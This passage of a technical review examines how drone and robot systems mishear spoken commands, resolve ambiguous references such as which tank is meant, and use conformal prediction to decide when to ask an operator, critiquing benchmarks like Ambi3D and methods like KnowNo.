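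The paper doesn't make clear what the catastrophic failure rate is a proportion of. It can hardly be all commands, because without the repair the system chose the wrong action for only 15% of commands in clean audio, while the catastrophic failure rate was 32%. If it is a proportion of critical commands, then even with the repair about one in fourteen went wrong in clean audio and about one in seven in noise. The researchers aimed for a rate close to zero at any noise level.

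If the confirmation rule requires an operator to approve every critical command, a mistaken ABORT should reach the drone only when the operator approves it by mistake. The experiment had no operators, so the failure rate probably describes the software acting alone. An attentive operator would catch many of these errors, but the study did not measure how many.

The test may have been harder than real use in one respect, because some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. But real supervisors hesitate, correct themselves and talk to colleagues with the microphone open. If a colleague is called Sophie, a repair rule that changes her name to "show feed" produces a command that nobody gave.

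The figures show that the repair is worthwhile, but a system that gets three commands in ten wrong in clean audio is not yet dependable.

### The fall at Changi

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 real utterances, about 1.2 hours of speech, from the ground-control frequencies at Singapore Changi Airport in March 2025. For each utterance, a language model had to identify the type of action, such as HOLD, TAXI or CONTACT, and fill the slots that mattered for that action.

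Each answer received two scores. The risk score gives partial credit according to how much each slot matters. Five licensed controllers from Beijing rated the slots, and their average ratings were 1.00 for a callsign, 0.95 for a runway, 0.65 for a vehicle and 0.05 for a greeting. An instruction to give way has two critical slots, the callsign and the other vehicle, so a model that gets the action and the callsign right but the vehicle wrong scores 1.00/1.65, or 0.61. If it also gets the action wrong, it scores zero, because giving way is a high-risk action. Getting the action wrong multiplies the score by 0.4 for a medium-risk action and by 0.8 for a low-risk one.

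This score can still give too much credit. For example, a model that gives the instruction to the wrong aircraft but names the right vehicle gets 0.39 of a point. The strict score gives zero unless the action and every critical slot are correct.

On clean, human-checked transcripts, a version of Google's Gemini 3 had the best risk score, 0.69, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the best strict score, 0.42. Both models date from late 2025. For the test with real audio, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, transcripts from five speech recognisers. Its risk score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to between 0.04 and 0.07 with four versions of Whisper, and to 0.01 with wav2vec2. Its strict score fell from 0.16 to 0.00 with all five.

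GPT-4o-mini identified the type of action about as well from the Whisper transcripts as from the clean ones, so accuracy fell mainly on the callsigns, runways, taxiways and limits on movement. A system could therefore recognize an instruction to hold without identifying which aircraft must hold or where.

It is unclear how much of the fall would remain with better components, because Chang and colleagues tried their better models only on clean text. GPT-4o-mini's weakness cannot explain the fall alone, since the same model read the clean transcripts. But a stronger model might have repaired more of the errors, and the described set-up included no instruction to expect words that merely sound like the right ones.

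The recognisers are a bigger problem because none of them was trained on air traffic speech. At Daytona Beach, untuned Whisper had a word error rate of 66.84%, which Park and Yang cut to 26.09% by training it on about 41 minutes of local recordings. Chang and colleagues give no word error rates for Changi, where the speakers and radios are different, but a rate similar to untuned Whisper's would garble most callsigns.

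The rule for matching text may account for some of the rest. Chang and colleagues count a slot as correct only if more than 90% of its words match the reference, so every word must be right in a callsign of up to nine words. Untuned Whisper also tends to write numbers as digits. If the reference is "two five right" and the transcript is "25 right", the words don't match even though the meaning is the same. Park and Yang convert both forms to a common one before scoring. Chang and colleagues standardised their reference slots but don't describe doing the same for the output of the voice test.

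The strict score of 0.00 gives some reason to suspect that part of the measured loss comes from how numbers are spelled. It means that fewer than five of the 1,000 utterances came out fully correct. Some utterances, such as an instruction to stand by, need only the right action and callsign, and even a poor recogniser should get a few of those right. Recognition errors surely caused a large loss, but the tenfold fall probably overstates the loss to expect in a well-built system. Rescoring the same outputs with the numbers in a common form would show how much of the fall is due to spelling.

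### Training for the job

The most effective remedy so far is to train the recogniser on recorded speech from the work it will be used for. Recent results are available for recognisers trained on aviation speech. *ASTRA* (2026) includes figures for WhisperATC, an earlier family of these models, and *ATCCaps* (2026) introduces a new collection of recordings and tests a tuned version of Whisper on it.

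| Reported by | Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chung | Simulated control, headset microphone | 1.18% |
| *ASTRA* | Simulated control, headset microphone | 1.19% |
| *ATCCaps* | Its own test recordings | 14.85% |
| Chung | Real radio, Czech-accented | 16.70% |
| *ASTRA* | Real radio, several airports | 16.74% |
| *ATCCaps* | Real radio, Czech-accented | 20.02% |
| Park and Yang | Real radio, Daytona Beach | 21.88% |

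On real radio, these systems still get roughly one word in every five to seven wrong, compared with about one in 85 on simulated speech. A developer who quotes only the error rate on simulated speech therefore tells readers very little about how the system would perform on a radio frequency in actual use. Progress on noisy radio has been slow, since Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues had already reached a word error rate of 15.9% on one noisy radio dataset in 2023.

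The training data has to be local, too. In the same 2023 study, a recogniser whose training included hand-transcribed London radio traffic had a word error rate of 7.5% on London recordings. A recogniser of the same design, trained on 500 hours of automatically transcribed radio from elsewhere, had a rate of 26.7%.

Local recordings are expensive to transcribe, so Park and Yang tried adding 288 synthetic transmissions to their 673 real ones. In their first run, this cut the word error rate from 26.09% to 21.88%. Correctly transcribed runways rose from 61 to 66 out of 74, but complete callsigns fell from 79 to 76 out of 133 and headings from 17 to 16 out of 23. The drops in callsigns and headings are small enough that they could easily be chance. When they repeated the training five times with different random starting points, the average gain in word error rate was less than one percentage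 point, and the synthetic speech helped in only three of the five runs.

### Telling the software what to expect

Radar shows which aircraft are nearby, so it can supply a list of the callsigns a controller is likely to say. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues made a speech recogniser favour possible word sequences that matched a callsign on this list. With about 200 entries per utterance, the share of callsigns it got right rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. Their abstract gives a figure of more than 96%, but that comes from a test in which the list held only the correct callsign, which isn't possible in real traffic.

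A callsign list makes a speech recognition error less likely to produce the callsign of an aircraft that isn't there. It helps much less when two similar callsigns are both on the list, which is the more dangerous case. It can also make the system mistake an unlisted aircraft's callsign for a listed one.

Drone designers can restrict the recogniser further because their vocabulary is smaller. In the prototype described in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, the recogniser considers only a fixed list of allowed phrases and marks everything else as unknown. If the list includes "show feed" but not "Sophie", the recogniser can't transcribe "show feed" as "Sophie". The program discards any utterance that matches no command, so the operator has to repeat it. The developers have so far tried the prototype only in the laboratory.

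### Working from the sound itself

Another approach is to give the audio directly to a language model that accepts sound as well as text. In principle, such a model can use information about what controllers say as it recognizes the words. On simulated speech, Chung's model had a word error rate of 1.18%, against 3.12% for a tuned Whisper. The advantage on real radio is less certain. Chung's 16.70% in the table is lower than an earlier result of 17.56%, but the earlier result covered the full set of recordings, and Chung left out utterances of fewer than four words.

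Chung's system also labels callsigns, commands and values such as altitudes. It got everything right in 21 of 56 test samples. Its F1 score, which drops for both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.955 for callsigns but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values. Chung blames inconsistent reference labels, such as one that includes the "at" in "at one four knots". That explains some of the errors, but the scores on the training data were all above 0.97, so the model may also have learned its examples too closely. The labelling step works from the model's own transcript, so it cannot recover a word lost in transcription.

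### Keeping the second guess

Most systems, including Ameri and colleagues', pass on only the recogniser's best guess, so "abort" arrives with no sign that "report" may have been a close second. A recogniser can instead output several candidate transcripts. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) describes how a language model can use these candidates to write a new transcript, which may be better than any of them.

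The gains from having a language model choose among candidate transcripts can be modest. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) gave a model five candidates for each stretch of recorded meetings, and it removed about 6% of the word errors. Choosing the best candidate every time would have removed 28%, so the list often held better words that the model didn't pick. A language model favours whatever is likely in context, and a drone supervisor is likely to say both "report" and "abort".

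A safer use of the list is to check whether the candidates lead to different actions. If they do, the system can detect the mishearing as an ambiguity and ask the operator.

Parashar and colleagues also tested software that asks the speaker to repeat only the words most likely to be recognised better on a second hearing. This removed 16% of the word errors when a recording from a close microphone stood in for the reply, and 23% when the reply was synthetic speech. The software interrupted about five times a minute, which no controller would tolerate, though a recogniser trained for the job should need fewer interruptions.

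Repetition doesn't help with words that sound the same, however. If a supervisor repeats "two", the system may well hear "too" again. In such cases, changing the vocabulary is easier than changing the software. In Ameri and colleagues' tests, the system recognized "altitude" almost perfectly even in noise, while "zoom" did worst of all the commands, and "Drone four, zoom" once became "Drone person". Aviation solved a similar problem long ago by having pilots say "niner" so that nobody mistakes a nine for a five.

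## How does a machine match words to its surroundings?

Even with a correct transcript, a drone's software has to work out where to fly. It must match "the tank by the gate" to a particular tank and check whether any other tank fits the same words.

### From words to a count

Grounding takes four steps. The software first parses the instruction into an action, a target and any details that narrow the target down. In "Inspect the tank by the gate and get close", the action is "inspect", the target is "tank" and the narrowing detail is "by the gate".

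The software then lists the possible readings of the instruction. A detector searches the camera images for tanks, and a distance test keeps the ones near the gate, which leaves the water tank and the fuel tank. As before, "get close" could be a detail of the inspection, a separate flight or a zoom, so the two tanks give six possible readings.

The system then checks the readings against what the drone can do. If the drone's camera can't zoom, four readings remain. Flying close as part of the inspection and flying close as a separate command end at the same spot, so the four readings lead to only two different flights.

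The last step is to count the remaining readings. If there is one, the drone can go on to its safety checks. If there are none, the instruction is infeasible. Here there are two, so the software needs more information.

A program can't tell from the site's ten-metre rule which tank the supervisor meant, so it is safer for it to keep the fuel tank as a possible meaning and mark that reading as forbidden. Even the zoom test can mislead, because a supervisor may forget which camera a drone carries.

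### Models that list but don't count

Many systems don't check how many objects match an instruction. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes robot models that turn instructions directly into actions, and so fail on "Give me the mug" when there are several mugs.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, tested five vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The test had 457 questions about photographs, such as "What color is the car?", and each question had several possible answers. A correct response listed the options or asked which one the person meant. Without further guidance, the models committed to a single answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

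Telling the models to list the candidates first helped some more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded correctly 89% of the time, but the other four did so only 15% to 45% of the time, often listing several cars and choosing one anyway. Those four needed a fixed procedure of inspecting the marked candidates, judging whether exactly one fits, and only then deciding. With this procedure, all five models responded correctly 87% to 91% of the time, and they still handled at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly.

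The procedure doesn't always help. On a second set of photographs, Gemini did better with the plain list (71%) than with the procedure (61%). Once the candidates are in a list, drone designers can use ordinary code to count them instead of a language model.

### Inferring the meaning or asking for it

When two readings remain, the software can look for other evidence of what the operator meant, such as a pointing hand. Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, combine pointing with words by giving each candidate object $h$ a score:

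$$\text{score}(h) = c_h \times \max_{x \in h} p(g \mid x)$$

Here $c_h$ is a vision-language model's confidence that the object fits the words. The second term is the probability of the observed pointing direction $g$ if the person meant point $x$, where $x is the point on the object that best matches $g$. Dividing each score by the total converts it to a probability. If the words fit both tanks equally and the pointing direction is four times as probable for the water tank, the water tank's probability is 80%.

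In 100 everyday scenes, the system chose the right target 83% of the time, compared with 46% without pointing and 51% without words. Letting the robot ask one yes-or-no question raised the number of successful planning runs from 20 to 22 out of 24. In one run, the robot asked a question when the two most likely bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41.

Those scenes were all within three metres. The model allows for an error of 0.044 radians in the direction in which a person sees the target. At 60 metres that is about 2.6 metres sideways, which could be enough to confuse two neighbouring tanks. Gaze can also mislead. *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a case in which four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, judged that a person facing the camera was looking at it, although the person's eyes were turned left. One example doesn't give an error rate, but the supervisor's glance at the water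 tank could be misread in the same way.

A machine can also use earlier conversation. *PARAssist* (2026) describes service robots that fill in a person's missing preferences from remembered conversations. This is sound if the supervisor has just said, "There's a stain on the water tank." It is much weaker if the drone has only inspected the fuel tank on each of the last ten mornings, because that routine makes the fuel tank a likely target but gives no information about today's stain.

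Inference is reasonably safe when the evidence comes from the operator and concerns the current instruction, or when a wrong choice would have minor consequences. When the software relies instead on what people usually mean, it is making a hidden guess. Ding and colleagues imagine a surgeon asking a robot for "the vial" from a tray that holds a herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. A robot that always passes the more commonly requested vial will usually be right, which makes the guessing harder to notice.

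### The Ambi3D benchmark

Ding and colleagues built Ambi3D to test whether a model can tell that an instruction is ambiguous in a particular scene. It has 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes scanned in 3D. Of these, 10,480 are clear and 11,601 are ambiguous, in four types:

- Instance (5,333): "the cup" in a room with several cups.
- Action (2,302): "Adjust the pillow on the bed", which could mean fluffing it, straightening it or moving it aside.
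- Attribute (2,216): "the comfortable couch" when there are several couches.
- Spatial (1,750): "the lamp to the left of the desk", where left depends on the viewpoint.

The types of ambiguity overlap. "Inspect the tank" would be an instance ambiguity, but "the tank by the gate" resembles "the chair near the table", which the benchmark counts as spatial because several chairs are near the table.

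About 37% of the instructions began as questions that people had written about the scenes. A language model wrote another 34% to be ambiguous. Experts wrote the rest to look ambiguous but have a clear meaning, such as "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs. A model that flags every common noun as ambiguous will get these wrong.

Three annotators from a trained group of twelve judged each instruction against its scene. The researchers kept an instruction only if all three agreed on whether it was ambiguous. Only two had to agree on the type of ambiguity.

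Ding and colleagues then tested six language models built for 3D scenes and four built for video, without training them on the task. Calling every instruction ambiguous would score 52.5%, and six of the ten models did worse. Most were strongly biased toward one answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video correctly labeled 98% of the clear instructions but detected only 3% of the instance ambiguities.

### How AmbiVer gathers its evidence

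The team's own method, AmbiVer, collects views of the candidate objects before it judges. It parses the instruction, builds an overhead map from a video of the scene, selects about 100 frames and runs an object detector on each.

The same cup will appear in many frames, so the software must avoid counting it more than once. For each detection, it draws a line from the camera's position through the detected object. Two detections count as one object if their lines pass within 30 centimetres of each other, the angle between the lines is at most 60 degrees, and the detections are roughly similar in size. AmbiVer keeps up to six objects and picks a clear view of each. A vision-language model receives these views with the map and the parsed instruction. It returns a verdict and, if needed, a question.

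| Correct verdicts | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-3D | LLaVA-Video | AmbiVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 27.5% | 59.6% | 90.4% | 53.6% |
| Action | 23.3% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 58.6% |
| Attribute | 66.7% | 95.6% | 97.2% | 87.6% |
| Spatial | 48.7% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| Clear instructions | 78.2% | 54.3% | 20.5% | 67.7% |
| All | 56.8% | 64.2% | 57.9% | 66.2% |

Qwen3-VL is the most informative comparison, because AmbiVer uses a model from the same family to judge instructions. AmbiVer's better evidence raised overall accuracy by more than nine points over Qwen3-VL and nearly doubled the share of instance ambiguities caught. AmbiVer beats every rival on the overall figures, but not on all metrics, as Ding and colleagues claim. LLaVA-3D did better on three of the four types of ambiguity, and finished two points behind overall because it wrongly flagged more of the clear instructions as ambiguous.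 AmbiVer missed almost half of the instance ambiguities and wrongly flagged about a third of the clear instructions.

Accuracy fell to 58.6% when the detections weren't merged, but the 30-centimetre setting can also hide an ambiguity. If two vials stand ten centimetres apart on a tray, any line through one passes within ten centimetres of any line through the other, so the software can merge the vials into one candidate. The language model might still detect the second vial in the picture, but the vial won't be on the list.

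The other models improved a great deal with training, reaching 76.9% to 82.8% on 2,131 held-out instructions after training on the rest. AmbiVer scores 84.8% in that comparison, though the paper doesn't make clear whether its language model was also trained.

A further test used 2,079 instructions in seven new scenes, three of them outdoors. AmbiVer scored 71.5% and the best competing system 64.1%. Since 64.3% of the instructions were clear, a program that never flagged an instruction as ambiguous would have matched that competitor. Only three cases involved ambiguity of instance or texture, so the test provides little evidence about identical objects outdoors.

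All these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier. The newest models are much better at spatial relations. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. A current model would probably score well above 66% on Ambi3D. AmbiVer's speed may be a bigger problem, because it takes about 7.5 seconds per instruction, mostly to detect objects.

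### Is ambiguity a fact about the scene?

Ding and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of the instruction and the scene, so they argue that a system shouldn't infer it from its own confidence. A model's confidence can be high for an instruction with two readings and low for a clear one. If an instruction could refer to either of two tanks by the gate, it is ambiguous whatever probability the software gives to each. This is a good reason to count the matching objects before consulting a confidence score, even one that calibration has improved.

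But calling this kind of ambiguity "objective", as the paper does, is too strong. The annotators had only a sentence and a 3D scan, without the gestures or earlier conversation that can settle what an instruction means. The definition also depends on the robot's task, because an instruction counts as ambiguous if missing information would force "hazardous guesswork", and a guess that is harmless in a kitchen may be hazardous in surgery. AmbiVer still relies on a language model's judgement, though it gives the model better evidence.

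The benchmark leaves out cases on which annotators disagreed, which makes its labels look more objective than the judgements behind them. The team's prompt for generating ambiguous actions gives "Clean the desk" as an example, since it could mean wiping, dusting or tidying, but the prompt for judging instructions treats "clean the table" as clear enough. Annotators could easily disagree about such a sentence.

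The cases that remain are easier for people and probably for models, so accuracy is likely to be lower on everyday instructions than on these. The discarded cases would also have been useful, because if three trained people can't agree on whether an instruction is clear, an operator and a robot may not agree either, and the robot has a good reason to ask for clarification.

### Instructions that arrive during a task

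Ambi3D treats every instruction as if the robot were idle. But if a supervisor tells a drone to "check the other tank too" halfway through an inspection, the meaning of "other" depends on which tank the drone is already inspecting.

*CIRRA* handles new requests that household robots receive during a task. It requires each request to match exactly one skill and have a definite location. If either is missing, the system asks for it rather than inferring it, and offers a short list of options that the robot could carry out. It then interrupts the current task, fits the new job into a visit already planned, or queues it. Each skill is labeled according to whether the robot may stop at any moment, only at safe points, or not until it has finished.

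The researchers tested this on 120 written episodes. For example, the robot can add "Switch off the bedside lamp too while you're in there" to its current task, but it should ask a question if told "Turn off the lamp too". With a small language model, the system chose the right response in 74.2% of episodes, compared with 59.2% when the same model chose directly and 44.2% for the best method that rewrites the robot's plan. With a larger model, the system reached 91.6% and the direct choice 87.5%, so the system's lead over the direct choice shrank from 15 points to about 4.

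Only 21 episodes require a question, some of them because of the designers' own rules. For example, the designers decided that a vague destination never identifies a place, so "The kitchen recycling goes out too" requires a question, although many households would find it clear. In 125 trials on a humanoid robot, the system averaged 95.6% correct decisions and always interrupted at the right moment, but those trials didn't test ambiguity.

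### Objects the robot has to look for

Some instructions, such as "I am thirsty", name no object. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system that responds by working out what kind of object would help. GPT-5 proposes an object, a detector finds candidates, and GPT-5 picks one. A faster component then compares camera images with stored examples almost ten times a second. If nothing matches well, the robot approaches a promising area or looks inside a closed space, such as a fridge.

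AIDE planned correctly for 83% of 200 test cases with generated pictures and 88% of 200 with real ones. The best competing system reached 49% and 54%. When the detector couldn't find the needed object, AIDE's success fell to 64% and 65%. The team drew the test cases from a collection it built and screened using AIDE's own reasoning module, which may have favoured AIDE. On a real robot, AIDE was right in 96.1% to 99.7% of camera frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the test covered only six instructions.

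AIDE infers what an ambiguous instruction means, whereas *CIRRA* would ask. Inferring works well enough when someone is thirsty, because they will usually accept any drink. But the test counts any suitable object as a success, so it doesn't show what happens when one suitable object is more dangerous than another. AIDE's fast component also detected only 57% to 64% of its own failures, so it made many wrong choices without warning.

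### The hidden second tank

Suppose a lorry hides the water tank from the drone's camera. The system parses the instruction correctly, but the detector lists only the fuel tank. The drone is able to inspect that tank, so the system counts one possible target and the drone flies to the wrong tank without pausing. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can't recover an object the detector missed, and Lu and colleagues assume that the target is somewhere in the scene their system has reconstructed.

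Such misses are likely from the air, where targets look small, disappear behind other things and change with height and angle, as *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes. For *UniRef-UAV*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 156,987 queries about drone images, of which 22% fit several objects and 7% fit none. When a target was present, detectors trained on ordinary photographs found exactly the right set of objects at most 11.6% of the time. Training on drone images raised the best result to 54.6%. In the remaining cases, the detector missed, added or misplaced at least one object.

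These were small detectors, but vision is a weak point for the largest models too. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) attributes 73% of wrong answers on elementary tasks to visual perception, which extra reasoning time did little to improve. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), the most common cause of failure, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue.

Asking the operator may not help either if the requested object is out of view. Liu and Yang (2026) compared four methods on nine tabletop scenes, with one trial each, in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*. In two scenes, the requested medicine box was outside the camera's first view. The system that could move its camera found the box both times, while the three with a fixed camera chose wrongly both times. In one of these scenes, two of the fixed-camera methods asked a question, but the only options they offered were wrong, and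 the person settled on a box that was in view.

The hidden tank is harder to detect than the missing medicine. The person had named the medicine, so the software could read the labels and find that none matched. "The tank by the gate" does match the fuel tank, and nothing in the picture shows that there is a second one. The drone's designers therefore have to add a check. They could make the drone circle the area before it counts the tanks, or have it compare its count with a site register and stop if the register lists two tanks and the camera shows one. The register would have to be current.

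## Can a machine be guaranteed to ask when it is unsure?

Once the drone's software has listed both tanks, it needs a rule for when to ask the supervisor and when to go ahead. With fixed confidence thresholds like those of Ameri and colleagues, the designers can't tell how many wrong flights to expect, because answers to which a language model assigns 90% confidence may be right much more or much less often than that.

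Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases with known answers. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, if certain assumptions hold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this method to build KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in plain language. The robot acts if the set contains only one answer and asks for help if it contains several.

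### From 400 examples to one threshold

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few sample tasks. The model proposes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which letter is correct. The probability the model assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.

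The method scores letters because language models tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of meaning. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help on every task with a vague quantity such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of them when they scored letters.

To calibrate the system, the researchers collected 400 scenarios of the kind the robot would meet and marked the right option in each. Every scenario gets a nonconformity score:

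$$s_i = 1 - p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the right option in scenario $i$. The score is near 0 when that probability is high and near 1 when it is close to zero.

The designers then choose an error allowance $\epsilon$. They sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$:

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

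The brackets mean "round up". With 400 scenarios and an allowance of 15%, $401 \times 0.85 = 340.85$, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option $y$ whose probability is high enough:

$$C = \{\, y : p(y) \geq 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.78. The system then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.22. For "inspect the tank by the gate and get close", the model might produce these figures:

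| Option | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the fuel tank | 0.55 | Yes |
| Inspect the water tank | 0.31 | Yes |
| Zoom in on the fuel tank | 0.08 | No |
| Inspect the gate | 0.04 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the drone asks which tank the supervisor means. If the model had given the fuel tank 0.80 and the water tank 0.15, only the fuel tank would have remained, and the drone would have flown to the wrong tank without asking. The 15% error allowance covers mistakes like this.

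### Why the threshold works

As Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, the proof depends only on ranks. The new scenario has a score, although nobody can calculate it before learning the right answer. If the scenario comes from the same source as the 400 calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to land in any position when all 401 scores are sorted. The right option is in the set whenever the new score is no larger than the 341st smallest calibration score, and the chance of this is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%.

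This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A weaker model leads to a looser threshold, so the system keeps more options and asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time with either Google's PaLM 2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but it asked for help on 67% of tasks with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. With the 341st smallest score as the threshold, nearly half of those sets would give a true rate slightly below 85%. Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that their own set would give at least 85%, so they used a more cautious threshold. For 400 scenarios, that threshold is about the 357th smallest score.

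An 85% success rate on each of four steps would mean only about 52% for the whole task if the errors were independent. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task once, using the step where the model was least confident in the right action, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

### KnowNo on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions with unusual names ("receptacle"), vague quantities or loose positions ("next to"). Across 200 trials for each kind of instruction, KnowNo came closer to its 85% target overall than the alternatives. The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches the target, which works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

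The researchers also tested both methods on real robots, and adjusted Simple Set to plan correctly as often as KnowNo so that they could compare the amount of help:

| Task | Method | Correct plans | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo (75% target) | 76% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | None |
| Kitchen errands | KnowNo (85% target) | 87% | 67% of tasks |
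| | Simple Set | 87% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | None |

The paper's main result is that KnowNo reduces human help by 10 to 24%. The 24% reduction came from the more ambiguous simulated instructions, and in both real-robot tests the reduction was 14 percentage points. A person sorting food with the robot might barely notice the difference, since 92% of KnowNo's trials still included at least one request for help, compared with 100% for Simple Set.

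The guarantee does not ensure that the robot asks whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen trial, someone told the robot to "put the soda in the drawer" when there were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, and acted on it without asking. The trial counted as a success because the person happened to mean that option. Ren and colleagues cite the example as a sign that the model is biased towards top drawers.

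KnowNo's guarantee concerns how often the robot ends up with the right plan. It doesn't ensure that the robot asks whenever an instruction is ambiguous. A drone that always guesses "fuel tank" can meet its target success rate if supervisors usually mean the fuel tank.

### What has to be true

The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration scenarios. If a site calibrates its drones on routine summer inspections, the guarantee doesn't cover instructions given during a fire.

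Success doesn't always fall when conditions change. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tested KnowNo on 100 household scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. With a target of 85%, its success rate was 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5. But the change can be hard to spot. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the questions stayed the same, but the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% after language models saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer. Drones that share their interpretations with one another could have the same problem.

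*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) presents methods that correct for changes in the mix of case types, for example when emergencies become more common. The methods need a classifier that reliably identifies a new case's type, so they are little use for a kind of emergency that nobody thought to include.

The model also needs a complete list of the relevant objects, since it is unlikely to propose inspecting a tank hidden behind a lorry. The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, mainly because the robot's movements sometimes failed.

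The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, or stops the robot if the right option is missing. Suppose a drone asks about 67% of instructions and a tired supervisor answers 5% of the questions wrongly. About three more instructions in every hundred then go wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover these errors. In Liu and Yang's tabletop test, a person made this kind of mistake by accepting an option when all the options shown were wrong.

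The guarantee is an average over all instructions, which is its most serious limitation for dangerous work. Suppose 10 instructions in every 100 would be dangerous to misread. A system that gets 92% of the other 90 right but only 22% of those 10 still scores 85% overall.

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on only safety-critical household tasks, such as choosing a bowl for the microwave. Its sets of options included the right one 83% of the time, close to its 85% target. However, 64% of the sets also contained an unsafe option, so the robot would often have offered the person a dangerous choice.

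The average also doesn't show how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. On Liang and colleagues' main test of 200 tasks, KnowNo succeeded 84.5% of the time, almost exactly its target rate. It asked for help on 77.5% of the tasks, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. These figures don't support the assumption, which a supervisor might reasonably make, that a drone that sets off without asking is sure of its target.

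Designers can fix part of this by calibrating only on the dangerous cases. Feldman and colleagues did this for drone flights. A person watched recorded or simulated flights and stopped each one when it began to look unsafe, and the software learned from those moments which situations should trigger a warning. If the designers allow a 10% miss rate, the software will fail to warn in at most 10% of unsafe flights on average, however rare those flights are. A drone team could do the same with instructions that would be dangerous to misread. However, the method doesn't limit false alarms, and the team would have to find enough dangerous examples.

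### The price of a 0.1% error rate

A 15% allowance is far too generous for a drone beside a fuel tank, but a stricter one needs more examples. The position $k$ can't be larger than the number of calibration scores, which gives a minimum:

$$(N+1)(1-\epsilon) \leq N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1$$

For an error rate of 0.1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the minimum is 999 scenarios. With 998, the formula requires the 999th smallest score, which doesn't exist. The system can then meet its guarantee only by keeping every option, so it asks every time. KnowNo's 400 scenarios could support an error rate of about 0.25% at best.

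With only the minimum of 999 scenarios, the threshold would be the largest of their scores, so a single odd or mislabelled scenario could make the drone ask about nearly everything. The minimum rises to about 4,600 for the 99% confidence that Ren and colleagues wanted.

Labelling 4,600 scenarios is practical. It would take roughly 17 hours at the pace of Ren and colleagues, who needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step tasks. Finding enough scenarios is harder if the guarantee is to cover dangerous instructions specifically. If one logged instruction in a hundred is dangerous, a site needs about 100,000 logged instructions to collect 999 dangerous ones. Even then, the method counts a scratched tank and an explosion as equal errors, so a site needs a separate decision rule to weigh their severity.

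### A detector for surgical instructions

Davila and colleagues applied conformal prediction to instructions for surgical robots. Their system labels an instruction as ambiguous, clear or uncertain, and does not choose between possible actions. Five evaluators, all the same language model with different prompts, each rate the instruction's ambiguity from 0 to 10. One evaluator reasons through the instruction step by step. The other four look for unclear language, missing context, incomplete procedures and safety risks.

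The system then measures how unusual the ratings would be for an ambiguous instruction, and separately for a clear one:

$$\text{nonconformity} = |\mu - \mu_{\text{class}}| + 0.5\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the five ratings, $\mu_{\text{class}}$ is the average for calibration examples of that class, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the evaluators disagree. If about 10% or fewer of the calibration examples in a class are at least as unusual as the instruction, the system rules that class out. If it rules out just one class, the instruction gets the other label. If it rules out both or neither, the system labels the instruction "uncertain", and the robot can ask the surgeon, as it can with an ambiguous instruction.

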